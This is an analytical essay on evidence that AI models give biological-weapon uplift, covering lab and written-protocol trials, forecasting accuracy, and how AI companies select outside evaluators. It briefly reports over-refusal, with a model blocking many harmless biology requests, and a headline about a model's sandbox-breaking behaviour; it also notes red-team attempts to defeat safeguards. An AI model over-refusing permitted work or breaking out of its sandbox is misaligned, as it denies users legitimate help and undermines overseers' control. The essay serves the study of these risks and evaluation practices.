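Security analysts often judge plots that nobody has carried out, and they have assessed AI in the same way. In 2024, RAND, an American policy research organisation, asked 36 experts, students and novices to work in teams on plans for a hypothetical biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. Specialists in biology and security then graded the viability of each plan on a nine-point scale. Compared with the internet-only teams, teams with one model scored slightly lower and teams with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The plans had major flaws with or without a model. The teams used public versions of the models, which refused some requests.

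OpenAI tested a less restricted version of GPT-4 in a similar study that year, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Biologists with access to the model scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students 0.25 points higher, but again the differences were not statistically significant. AI companies have since replaced both studies' models several times.

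Later trials have found larger effects. In 2025, Anthropic reported that on a virus reconstruction task, people with biology doctorates scored 1.97 times as high with its Claude Opus 4.5 model as with the internet alone. The 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes a trial with 33 such biologists. Graders scored each written protocol as a fraction of full marks, and the average was 0.64 for biologists who had a model and 0.37 for those who had only the internet, a statistically significant difference. The graders did not consider even the best protocols fully viable.

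Such a fraction is hard to convert into a chance of success. A plan with ten essential steps, nine of them correct, might score 0.9 but would still fail. A rise from 0.37 to 0.64 could mean that the plans came much closer to working, or that they gained marks on steps that weren't preventing success.

Graded plans can cover parts of an attack that no laboratory trial includes, such as organisation and the choice of approach, but they rely on a grader's opinion instead of a physical result. If graders disagreed about the difficulty of laboratory work as strongly as Righetti's interviewees did, they could give the same plan very different marks. In its trials, Anthropic was also reporting on its own product.

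### Novices in a wet lab

From June to August 2025, Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, ran the largest laboratory trial. Righetti was one of its senior authors. The earlier laboratory studies had been short or had at most ten participants. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

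The tasks modelled stages of making a virus, using a harmless one. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Staff gave safety training but no technical instruction. Participants received only a list of goals and an inventory that included irrelevant materials.

The design comes from medical research. Hong and colleagues registered in advance that the main outcome would be completion of all three core tasks, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had submitted them. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

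People with models did better on other measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of people without models, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 intermediate steps across the tasks, and the model group had a higher success rate on 21 of them.

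Participants with models rated them less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, and those who used them more did no better at growing cells. Participants without models grew more confident that a model would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do the work may convey tacit knowledge better than text does.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis from November 2026, found another reason for the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans worked with a joint team from SecureBio and RAND that read participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on choosing the materials and method for assembling DNA, a step done at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with models who requested materials as having chosen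 correctly, but many of them had requested several options, only some of which were right. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong materials and four more used the wrong method.

That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench, and 12 of them did, a rate of 41%. If 56 people had chosen correctly and the same 12 had succeeded, the rate would have been 21%. The models had often given wrong advice, so part of what looked like a lack of manual skill was a lack of correct information. The 41% is an upper limit, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, because those who chose wrongly might also have failed at the bench. They may well have been less able to start with. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a repeat of the trial might find more uplift, but nobody has run one.

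### What a non-significant result means

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. When a trial finds no significant difference, there may be no effect, or the trial may have been too small to detect one. Hong and colleagues planned their trial expecting completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, which proved far too high. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed forecasters whose expectations were also far too high. Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so one or two more successes in either group would have changed the comparison.

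Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if that effect is real. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had 36% power to detect an effect if the models doubled the odds of completion, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had 73% power if the models tripled the odds.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a single statistical model and estimated that AI models make a novice 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes a lower chance of success, no effect and a more than twofold improvement. They estimated the probability of some benefit at about 86%. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main outcome they registered in advance.

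Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that the trial's main result still gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". A standard calculation from the counts supports this, giving a 95% interval for the difference in completion rates that runs from about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better. A gain of 10 points, as in the hypothetical trial that Righetti used for his estimate, lies outside that interval, so the result is some evidence against uplift that large from mid-2025 models. A doubling of the completion rate remains possible.

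### Why the results are compatible

The three trials from 2026 measured different things in different people.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Anthropic | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 33 biologists with doctorates | 153 novices |
| Models | Mid-2025 | Claude models, reported in 2026 | Mid-2025 |
| Work | Questions and computer tasks | Written protocols | Laboratory tasks |
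| Outcome | Correct answers | Fraction of full marks | All three core tasks completed |
| Without a model | About 5% | 0.37 | 6.6% |
| With a model | Over 17% | 0.64 | 5.2% |

The most plausible cause of the gap between the two novice trials is the kind of work they tested, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* draws the same conclusion from them. A correct answer ends the task in a question set, but in the laboratory the person still has to carry it out, notice when something goes wrong and ask the right question about it, several times in a row. The dates of the models cannot explain the gap, because participants in both trials used much the same ones. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because even the top of Hong and colleagues' pooled interval, 2.62, is below the roughly three-and-a-half-fold gain in accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found.

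The outcomes also differ in how much participants must do to succeed. Completing three core tasks requires passing every step in each, so if one step stops nearly everyone, a model can help with most of the others without changing how many people finish. The laboratory results fit this pattern, since the model group did better on almost all the intermediate steps but not on the whole sequence. People who pass an early step because of a model's help may also be less able, on average, than those who would have passed it anyway, and so more likely to fail the next one.

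Anthropic's trial differs from the laboratory trial in every row of the table, so nobody can tell how much of its larger effect comes from newer models. Anthropic's participants could probably spot more of a model's mistakes than novices could. OpenAI's 2024 study is consistent with this, since biologists gained more on average than students did, but that difference may have been due to chance.

The laboratory trial is the most relevant evidence for Righetti's question about laboratory success, although its result is imprecise and the models it tested are old. The computer trial measures more precisely something narrower, whether novices can get correct information. A virologist who cites the laboratory trial as proof that models don't help is generalising from the kind of work their own field measures, and so is an evaluator who cites the computer trial as proof that models do help.

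### What no public trial has measured

No laboratory trial published by early November 2026 had tested people with substantial experience. This is the most serious gap, because people with biology doctorates account for about three-quarters of the expected attacks in Righetti's estimate. Anthropic's trials with such people tested only written work. A trained biologist may need less help than a novice but may also make better use of it, and the existing results cannot show which effect is larger.

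No one had published a laboratory trial with 2026 models either. Beam's developers say their own wet-lab trials are at an early stage. Such trials are slow compared with the release of new models. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published it in February 2026, and two of the models they offered participants were released during the trial. Question sets can show within days that a new model answers more questions correctly, but they don't measure whether it makes its users more capable.

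Hong and colleagues also left out stages that a real attacker would face. Their participants had an equipped laboratory and materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The trial lasted eight weeks, whereas Righetti's survey respondents expected most successes to come from people who kept going for at least six months. A model that helps someone persist, or recover from a failure in the fourth month, would show little benefit in so short a trial.

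Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, says in its *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026) that the risk of a whole attack is very hard to test, so evaluators rely on "snapshots" of its parts. She also asks whether a model could motivate someone to cause harm. Righetti's estimate depends heavily on that possibility, but none of the four methods measures it. Researchers can give volunteers a model and a laboratory, but they cannot recruit people who want to cause an epidemic and count how many more of them attempt it after using a model.

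## Testing which communities judge well

Before Active Site released the results of its laboratory trial, 77 people from three communities made numerical predictions of them. The trial then showed how far off the predictions were, which seldom happens in the debate over uplift. Forecasts like these could give a community the kind of track record that Goldman thought was potentially the best guide to whom to trust, as long as someone scores them in a way that rewards honest answers.

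### How to score a forecast

The most common scoring rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster states and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a virologist gives three events probabilities of 90%, 40% and 20%, and only the first happens. Her errors are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2, which square to 0.01, 0.16 and 0.04, so her average score is 0.07. An evaluator who gave the same events 60%, 30% and 30% would score about 0.11. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25.

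The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by stating the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes p and states q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and the last term disappears only when q equals p. Someone who believes 30% expects a score of 0.21 from saying so and 0.25 from saying 10%. Without the squaring, the rule would reward exaggeration, because the same person would expect an error of 0.42 from the honest answer and only 0.30 from answering zero.

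Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. If 30% of the events on a list happen, someone who answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but has an average error score of 0.21. To get a lower score, a forecaster must tell likely events from unlikely ones. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could do this 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives an average error score of 0.111 for superforecasters' median answers and 0.145 for the public's. Such comparisons are fair only when everyone answers the same questions, since anyone can earn a low score by picking easy ones.

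This method fails for rare catastrophes. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. In a year without an epidemic, their Brier scores are 0.000009 and 0.000225, and a third expert who said zero gets a perfect score. Thirty such years would give little reason to prefer the first expert to the second, as with the two ends of Righetti's range. The evidence would favour the first expert by twenty to one only after nearly 250 such years. In a year with an epidemic, the first two experts' scores would still be close, at 0.994 and 0.970. A logarithmic rule, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, would separate them more and give the third expert an unlimited penalty, but only after an epidemic.

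*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* considers calibration training especially important for panels on biological risk, because they have no record of attacks to learn from. Trainees typically answer questions with known answers, say how sure they are, and then see how often they were right. This may reduce general overconfidence, but it cannot show whether a virologist is well calibrated about epidemics. The best available substitute is to score communities on smaller questions that bear on the risk and have answers within months.

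### Forecasts of the laboratory trial

Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that surveys experts and skilled forecasters, asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of novices would complete all three core tasks using only the internet, and what share would do so using AI models as well.

| | Internet only | With models | Change in points | Ratio |
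|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8.2% | 16.2% | +8 | 1.98 |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% | +10 | 1.33 |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% | +15 | 2.25 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. All the medians were too high, but the superforecasters' were closest to the results. A standard calculation from the trial's counts gives ranges for the true completion rates of about 3% to 14% without models and 2% to 13% with them. The superforecasters' 8% is well inside the first range, and their 16% is a little above the second. The virologists' 30% and 40% are far above both ranges, so bad luck in the trial cannot explain their error.

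It is less certain that the communities really differ, because the samples are small. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and found p-values of 0.065 for the forecasts with models and 0.179 for those without. Comparing superforecasters with the two expert groups combined gave 0.239 and 0.727. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large if the groups did not really differ, and none of these four differences is statistically significant at the usual cut-off of 0.05. The p-values come from t-tests, which compare averages, but the published forecasts are medians. A few extreme answers can shift an average and make it less certain, which may be why medians as far apart as 8.2% and 20% came with a p-value of 0.727.

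A second check, called a bootstrap, draws new samples at random from the original answers and recalculates the medians each time. In more than 75% of the draws, superforecasters had the lowest medians, followed by biosecurity experts and then virologists. Parry and colleagues call this ordering robust, which is generous for a result that may fail in almost a quarter of draws. Still, three groups can fall into six possible orders, so this one appeared much more often than it would by chance.

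The list of top scorers supports the same conclusion. Parry and colleagues scored range forecasts on 12 questions with known answers, using a rule that rewards forecasts for being both accurate and informative. The top 15 scorers were ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. If scores were unrelated to community, the chance of finding no virologist in the top 15 would be about 1.5%. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cut-off was arbitrary, as Parry and colleagues acknowledge, and nobody had proposed in advance to count the virologists above it.

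### Why the ranking changes for uplift

The superforecasters were better at predicting how many novices would finish, but not clearly better at predicting uplift. Their median forecasts imply that models would double the completion rate, while the virologists' imply an increase of a third. The observed rate was about a fifth lower with models, so the virologists were closer in relative terms. In percentage points, the two groups predicted nearly the same gain, and the superforecasters were slightly closer.

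The trial is also too imprecise to distinguish an increase of a third from a doubling. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate of 1.4 is very close to the virologists' ratio, but its wide interval also includes the superforecasters' ratio.

The published medians also cannot show which community judged uplift best, because the ratio of two medians can differ from the median of the individual ratios. Suppose three virologists predict that models will raise the completion rate from 10% to 30%, from 30% to 40% and from 40% to 90%. The medians are 30% and 40%, which suggests an increase of a third. But the three virologists individually expect ratios of 3, 1.33 and 2.25, so the median virologist expects the rate to more than double. The individual forecasts could show which community judged uplift best.

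Righetti's calculation needs one success rate without a model and another with it, so both kinds of skill matter. On this evidence, an official should give superforecasters more weight on the rate without a model, but has little basis for preferring either community on the rate with one.

A single trial is a very short track record, and the two predictions are not independent tests, since anyone who overrates novices will tend to be too high on both. METR suggests running large trials about twice a year and recommends recording predictions in advance, as happened here. It puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and says the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money. A repeat of the trial may provide the next test. After learning the results, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey made a median prediction that 7% of novices with models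 would finish in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

### Judging consequences

Forecasting the danger from future AI models requires judging both how soon models will gain an ability and what would follow if they did. A community may be good at one and poor at the other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, most with doctorates, and 22 superforecasters made both kinds of judgement.

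The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if a model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The superforecasters' answers were similar. Most participants expected no model to match the top team until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then ran the comparison and found that o3, released in April 2025, already matched that team.

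Both groups were badly wrong about the date. Nobody can yet score the fivefold rise in risk, but it is possible to check whether the answers are coherent. The experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.5% given a high test score, but only 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, which assumes far more about what people can do. The gap is small enough to be noise, but a community with a firm grasp of the consequences should have put the risk clearly higher in the influenza scenario.

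The later survey raises another doubt. Parry and colleagues began work on it in August 2025 at the earliest, when o3 had been available for months, yet their median respondent put the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3%. If passing the test raised the risk to 1.5%, the answers should have been higher. The two surveys had different participants, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. The definitions differed too, but the later one also counted outbreaks that cost $1 trillion, which should have raised the estimate.

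The form of the question may explain part of the gap. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* points out that a conditional question is about what is likely if an event happens, while policymakers usually want to know what the event would cause. Someone who expects a model to match the top team in 2035, but must imagine it happening in early 2026, may picture AI advancing faster in every respect and raise their risk estimate for that reason. The 1.5% would then reflect the risk from very fast AI progress more than the effect of better answers about virology.

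Accuracy in forecasting the trial made little difference to risk estimates. The 15 best forecasters initially gave a median of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample, and estimates within each group differed by a factor of more than 70. When 65 of the respondents learned the results, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell to 0.2%, and the estimates moved closer together. When respondents assumed instead that a future trial found a completion rate of 25% with models and 5% without, the median rose to 0.7%.

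Some evidence suggests that experts and superforecasters disagree less about the effects of AI abilities than about their arrival. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study outside biology, both groups estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. When they assumed that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the experts' median was 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%. This suggests that a panel should ask separately about an ability's arrival and its effects, though the agreement doesn't show that either group is right.

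### Predicting AI progress

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in various risks, provides an early record of predictions about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers by 2025, and the two groups were almost equally accurate overall. Experts did better on four AI benchmarks, giving the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% from superforecasters. Experts gave an 8.6% probability, and superforecasters 2.3%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened that July. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple program that continued existing trends.

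Both groups have continued to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, people from industry, economists, superforecasters and the public. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented on the post that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct solutions.

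In a later LEAP survey, from April and May 2026, participants forecast the longest software tasks that AI models would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed.

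The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that superforecasters no longer predicted slower progress than experts. Their median date for eight-hour tasks was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. In the late-2025 survey, experts had tended to predict more progress than superforecasters where the two groups disagreed. An official who relied only on the 2022 tournament would have an outdated picture of both communities.

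Some LEAP questions cannot provide this kind of record. For the question about artificial general intelligence, panellists estimate how likely it is that most of them will agree that such a system exists, so a good score would partly reflect skill at predicting colleagues' opinions. Readers can easily misinterpret such answers. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its own account of one such question in *Introducing LEAP* after an outside critic explained the error.

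People who follow AI closely have sometimes done better at predicting test scores. A survey of 421 forecasters, mostly early-career AI professionals who expected rapid progress, asked about the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their medians with the results:

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
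| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| OpenAI raises its biological and related risk rating to "high" | 30% chance | It did |

Their knowledge of AI helped less with the risk rating, which also depends on biology. Epoch AI takes the last result and the institute's 2025 study as a sign that forecasters underestimate uplift. But the 2025 study showed only that they had underestimated a model's test score, and the rating was OpenAI's own judgement. When the laboratory trial measured uplift directly, forecasters in the later study had overestimated it. Experts who learn that they expected a high test score too late should therefore be wary of responding by raising their estimates of what novices can do.

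### Does a forecasting record carry over to AI risk?

Some people in AI safety think superforecasters' opinions on AI risk deserve almost no weight. They argue that a good record counts only within the subject where someone earned it, and superforecasters mostly earned theirs on short-term geopolitical questions. Critics who have discussed AI with superforecasters also report that many knew little about it and relied on how rarely new technologies have caused catastrophes. The critics object that this comparison assumes advanced AI will resemble earlier technologies, when it may have more in common with a new intelligent species.

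The tournament data support part of this objection. Superforecasters did worse than experts on AI progress, and accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with opinions on long-term risk. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%, and the short-term scores give no reason to prefer either estimate.

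Defenders of superforecasters reply that the experts' records don't transfer to AI risk either. The risk from an AI model depends on technology, regulation and how quickly people adopt it, and nobody has a proven record on all of these, so an "expert" may just be someone with strong opinions. Defenders accept that the poor results on AI benchmarks should lower confidence in superforecasters, but ask how much they should lower it for other kinds of questions. They also say it is circular to dismiss superforecasters for weak arguments, since the critic judges those arguments by the beliefs in dispute. The critics answer that the quality of someone's arguments is a legitimate reason to trust or distrust them, and Goldman's first source of evidence supports this view.

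Both positions are too general. Superforecasters underestimated AI benchmark results in 2022, but in 2025 they predicted completion rates in a laboratory trial more accurately than virologists, who know the subject far better. A forecasting record seems most useful for questions that closely resemble the earlier ones. Superforecasters' results on the trial are a reason to consult them about the next trial, but a much weaker reason to accept their estimate of the chance of an epidemic.

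Tests of AI forecasting systems are another reason to be cautious about how far forecasting skill extends. These systems now come close to the best people on ordinary forecasting questions. One won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest, in September 2026. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) found that ten professional forecasters outscored a team of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* disputes claims of parity. It reports Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059 for the best AI system on one set of questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer.

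But AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them, about a year before Astral Codex Ten described the result. The systems may have misunderstood the form of the question, and people may not have the same weakness. Still, estimating uplift also means answering a conditional question, so anyone hiring forecasters to do it should ask how well they have done on conditional questions.

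Agreeing with human experts would not be enough to show that an AI system can replace them. Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants wanted to assess AI-simulated experts, but noted that the human groups used for comparison disagree with one another. A simulated virologist whose forecasts for the trial matched those of real virologists would have been just as wrong about the novices.

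### The imitation test

The imitation game tests whether the person who oversees a panel can follow what each community is saying, which forecasting scores do not show. Harry Collins and his colleagues developed it from Alan Turing's proposal for judging machine intelligence. A judge with contributory expertise in a field sends written questions to two people she cannot see, one who works in the field and one who pretends to, and tries to tell which is which. Over many rounds, researchers subtract the number of wrong guesses from the number of right ones and divide by the total number of rounds, including those in which the judge could not decide. A result near 1 means judges can identify the pretender, and a result near 0 means they cannot.

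Collins took the test in 2006, after decades of studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves. He and a physicist from the field answered the same seven questions. Of the nine researchers who compared the answers, seven could not decide and two thought Collins was the physicist. In related experiments, judges found it hard to spot colour-blind people who claimed normal colour vision, but easy to spot people who falsely claimed perfect pitch. Colour-blind people spend their lives talking with people who see colours, whereas few people grow up among those with perfect pitch. These results fit Collins's view that people gain interactional expertise by spending a long time in conversation with a community.

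A company could use the test to choose someone to oversee a chain of component questions like Righetti's. A virologist would question the candidate and another virologist, and then a terrorism scholar would question the candidate and another terrorism scholar. Candidates could not use AI models, which can now supply expert-sounding answers. The company would also need more than a handful of judges, because ten judges who were only guessing would get at least eight choices right about one time in twenty.

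A candidate who passes the test can talk like a specialist, including about things that specialists get wrong. If a virologist had asked before the trial what share of novices would succeed using only the internet, the most convincing answer might have been 30%, more than four times the actual rate.

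## How AI companies choose and use outside experts

When an AI company assesses a new model for biological risk, it decides which specialists to ask, what to ask them and how much of the model to show them. Outsiders learn about these choices mainly from the model's system card. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, is a recent example.

### One assessment from start to finish

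Anthropic writes the threat models itself. In its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, the preceding version, a model reaches the CB-1 threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic ruled that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and repeated that ruling three weeks later in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

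Neither definition mentions how many people would want to make a weapon. Willingness to try was a main source of uncertainty in Righetti's estimate, but a terrorism scholar's view of it cannot affect whether a model crosses either threshold. By defining the thresholds by what a model can do, Anthropic has already decided that biologists, chemists and AI evaluators matter most.

The next step is to test the model with people. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's review of the new system card, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used the model on two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare-earth metals. Graders scored the teams' reports and estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored higher than 3 out of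 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was very good at reviewing literature but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other scenario. The quoted results include no group that worked without the model, so participants and graders could only estimate any time saved. Such estimates can be unreliable, as they seem to have been among participants who worked without models in Active Site's laboratory trial.

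Anthropic made the final ruling, again finding that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agrees but wants the company to say what result would have changed its mind. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review of the public evidence on the Mythos 5.1 ruling, found that most of Anthropic's case depended on exercises in which experts and non-experts failed to get good strategic judgement, original ideas or reliable technical guidance from the model. Such a ruling also depends on whom the company recruits to take part in the exercises and to grade them.

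Anthropic sells Mythos 5.2 only to people and organisations it has vetted, and sells everyone else Claude Fable 5.2, a more restricted version of the same model, so few outsiders see the model without its full safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. They may not all have tested it for biological risk. The METR findings that Mowshowitz quotes concern AI research, and METR tested an early version that was better at such research than the released one.

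OpenAI's procedure is similar, but more of the outside biology work is public. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers a version close to the one OpenAI planned to release and a "railfree" variant, apparently without the usual restrictions. The near-release version outscored every model SecureBio had previously tested on three of four knowledge tests. SecureBio published both a summary and its full assessment. OpenAI reports that outside testers also tried to defeat the safeguards of its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group reviews the evidence and the company's leaders decide.

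The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also leave approval to the company's own governance bodies. In its November 2025 launch announcement for Gemini 3, Google named the UK institute, Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode as outside testers but did not say which of them had examined biology. All three companies therefore consult outsiders but decide on approval themselves.

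### Which fields take part

Of the named testers, SecureBio is the most clearly a biology organisation. *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes a team drawn from virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy. The Center for AI Safety, which helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, has also contributed to Anthropic's work. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and added a credit to the centre two days later.

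None of the named organisations is mainly a terrorism research centre, a police or intelligence agency, an epidemiology institute or a training body for laboratory technicians. The companies may have consulted people from these fields without naming them, and the UK institute can ask other parts of government. Readers therefore can't tell whether a terrorism scholar, for example, was consulted on the assessment or agreed with it.

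These omissions matter more now than they did under Anthropic's older policy. *Section 2*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, says the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 focuses less on whether a model has crossed a threshold and more on overall risk. Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports covering all its models. Estimating overall risk requires a company to consider how many people would attempt an attack and how far an outbreak would spread, which it could leave out when deciding whether a model had crossed the CB-1 threshold.

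### Who selects and pays the reviewers

A company that chooses its reviewers can get a favourable answer even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose experts are evenly divided on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and a company privately asks three of them, whose opinions are independent. There is a seven in eight chance that at least one will say the model has not crossed it. If the company can stop the others from publishing, readers will usually see a sincere report in the company's favour and no sign that the experts disagreed.

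There is no public evidence that an AI company has blocked publication of a biology review, but some current terms would allow it. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of outside evaluator at Anthropic. SecureBio is at the lowest level, where evaluators do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results. Evaluators at the two higher levels do not need permission.

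Payment can influence reviewers even without instructions. A firm that hopes for another contract has a reason to phrase its doubts gently, and Goldman's comparison of cancer drug studies suggests how large the effect of sponsorship can be. The consulting firm Accenture was Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator that works within the company. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that the two have run a joint business group since December 2025.

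Anthropic announced the partnership on 18 September 2026. That day, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which says that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. Anthropic would not pay these evaluators directly, but it would still control their access.

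A company can have commercial motives for wanting either a reassuring or an alarming answer from outside experts. A finding of low risk lets it sell a model sooner and with fewer restrictions. A finding that the model can almost replace rare experts may worry regulators, but it also shows investors and drug companies that the product is powerful. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in the autumn of 2026, which strengthened both motives. A company's alarming claims are therefore not necessarily more honest than its reassuring ones.

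### Who wants the work

People who already worry about a risk are more likely to make a career of studying it. Suppose 20% of virologists think AI models give dangerous uplift, and those virologists are five times as likely as the rest to work in AI biosecurity. More than half of the virologists in AI biosecurity will then share that view, even if none of them knows anything their colleagues don't. A survey of these specialists would therefore overstate how concerned virologists are as a whole. The specialists may still be right, since some people worry about a risk because they have looked into it.

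Biosecurity experts' median forecasts for Active Site's trial were closer to the results than those of other virologists. This is mild evidence that selection has not made biosecurity experts greatly exaggerate novices' chances of success in the laboratory. They could still be biased on other questions, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

Selection also affects who stays at an AI company. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, apparently a repost of a CNBC report, mentions researchers who left Anthropic and then spoke publicly about existential threats. Each such departure leaves the remaining staff, who rule on thresholds, a little less worried on average.

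Biologists outside biosecurity have their own stake in these judgments, because safeguards against misuse can block their research. A virologist who says a model gives meaningful uplift may be arguing for limits on her own work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85% because too many of them were harmless. It continued to block virology and toxicology work that could also help an attacker. Blocks fell by about another 40% between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security, but Fable still refuses most biology research tasks.

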